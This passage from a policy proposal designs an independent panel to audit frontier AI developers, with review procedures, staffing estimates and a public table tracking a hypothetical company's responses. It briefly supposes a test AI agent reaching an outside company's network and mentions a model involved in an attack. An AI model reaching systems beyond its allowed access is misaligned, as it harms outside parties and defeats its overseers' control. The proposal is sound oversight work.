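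A combination of three procedures would cover most needs:

| | Yearly round | Release check | Urgent request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | On a date set in advance | When a new model reaches a higher danger threshold or is much more capable | After a serious incident or a credible complaint |
| What it covers | The whole company | One model | One event |
| How long it takes | 19 weeks | Ten working days | Seven days for the first answer, about six weeks for findings |
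| Main weakness | Findings may be old by publication | Little time to test anything | Usually comes after the harm |

For a release check, the company would only have to update its answers to the questionnaire. OpenAI did something similar in June 2026, when it gave METR updated answers to its pilot questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Two of the panel's staff would read the new answers and test results, then publish a page on what they had seen and what worried them.

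The panel could not block a release, and Northmere could launch the model before the ten days were over. The panel would then state on the page that the company had not waited. Companies would resist a compulsory delay, and a short check might not justify one. But a warning before release is more useful than a thorough report six months later, so the panel should publish whatever it has on the day of the launch.

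The urgent procedure needs to start with an order to preserve evidence, which GRETA's procedure lacks, because a company can delete or switch off what the investigators need, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Suppose that on 12 July 2028 a Northmere test agent reaches an outside company's network. The next day the panel's president tells Northmere to preserve the model, the logs and the staff messages, and to answer six questions by 20 July. Two panel members arrive on 24 July, and the panel publishes its findings on 21 August.

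### How many staff would the panel need?

The panel would need roughly 18 to 24 full-time staff, in addition to its members, to review six to ten developers every year. This estimate starts from the work needed to review one developer.

| Task for one developer | Staff × weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the questionnaire and contacting outsiders | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Reading the replies and choosing samples | 4 × 4 | 16 |
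| Studying tests and watching reruns | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| The visit | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| Analysis and drafting | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Comments, redactions and the final text | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Following up recommendations | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Four release checks | 4 × (2 × 1) | 8 |
| **Total** | | **68** |

If one person works 44 weeks a year after holidays and training, the panel needs:

- for six developers, 6 × 68 ÷ 44 = 9.3 staff
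- for ten developers, 10 × 68 ÷ 44 = 15.5 staff

Two urgent cases a year, at 11 person-weeks each, add the equivalent of half a full-time employee. Managers, lawyers, security specialists and administrators might add eight more, which would bring the totals to 17.8 and 24 full-time staff.

GRETA works with far fewer people. In 2025 its 11 staff supported 12 country visits, or about 0.9 staff per visit, and also served the Committee of the Parties. At that rate, an AI panel would need only six to nine people. But GRETA's staff don't inspect computer logs, rerun technical tests or check new releases, and its reports take far longer to appear.

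Audit practice gives higher figures. Apollo's team of six for four months amounts to two person-years for a study of one group of risks at one company. At that rate, six to ten companies would require 12 to 20 staff, not counting managers or lawyers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at its first assurance level and $1 million or more at its second. If each of the panel's staff cost $300,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 18 would cost about $900,000 per developer for six developers, and a staff of 24 would cost about $720,000 per developer for ten. Both amounts fall between the estimates for the two levels, so 18 to 24 staff may be slightly too few for an examination this broad.

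The panel would have to spread its visits over the year. If it sent all ten questionnaires in January, it would need 40 staff to make the visits in the same week of March. If it sent one every five weeks, a few teams could move from one company to the next. A panel of 15 members could also cover the visits, since with two members on each, every member would make one or two a year.

The panel would probably find it harder to hire staff than to pay them. It needs people who can find a mistake in a test of a model's hacking ability, and the developers want to hire the same people. It could start by reviewing six developers, with specialists borrowed for particular tests, and add the other four once it had trained its own staff.

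### A public table of what happened next

Northmere must reply to every recommendation by 20 November 2028, six months after publication, with evidence and the date of each change. The panel then checks the evidence and publishes its own verdict next to the company's. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes a public tracker of each company's policies, auditor and recent audit conclusions. Mitch and colleagues list corrective action plans and public disclosure of noncompliance among the tools for enforcing AI security rules. The table combines these ideas without adding a penalty.

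| Recommendation | Northmere's reply | Panel's verdict in December 2028 | Measure before | Measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge: test models before wide internal use | Done on 1 July | Done | Heron tested 19 days late | Both new models tested before wide use |
| Consider: have trained staff review alerts every day | Done on 1 September | Partly done, with no cover on public holidays | 9 of 60 alerts reviewed late | 5 of 60 reviewed late |
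| Invite: explain the concerns channel to contractors | Done on 12 June | Done | 4 of 10 contractors knew of it | 9 of 10 knew of it |
| Access: show the messages about Curlew | Refused again | Not done | No access | No access |

The panel would mark each recommendation "done", "partly done", "not done" or "cannot tell". If Northmere rewrote its framework so that a recommendation no longer applied, the panel would add "rule removed" to the entry. Without that label, a company could clear its list by deleting the promises it had failed to keep. Old entries should stay online permanently, including those in which the panel's advice looks poor.

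GRETA's published success stories lack this kind of before-and-after data and leave out the recommendations that states ignored. The panel's table would include both from the first year.

Late alerts at Northmere fell from 9 in 60 to 5 in 60, but two random samples of that size could easily differ that much by chance. A company that gets a bad report after an unusually bad year will also tend to improve the next year, even without advice.

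Asking every developer the same eight questions would help with the second problem. Suppose the panel tells Northmere and two other companies to review alerts faster, but has not yet visited three others with similar delays. If delays shrink equally at all six, the report probably caused little of the improvement. The panel could make the comparison fairer by drawing lots for the order of the first visits and collecting every company's figures before the first one. Six to ten companies are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and those waiting for a visit may improve in anticipation. But after three or four rounds, researchers would have hundreds of dated recommendations to study, including those that companies ignored.
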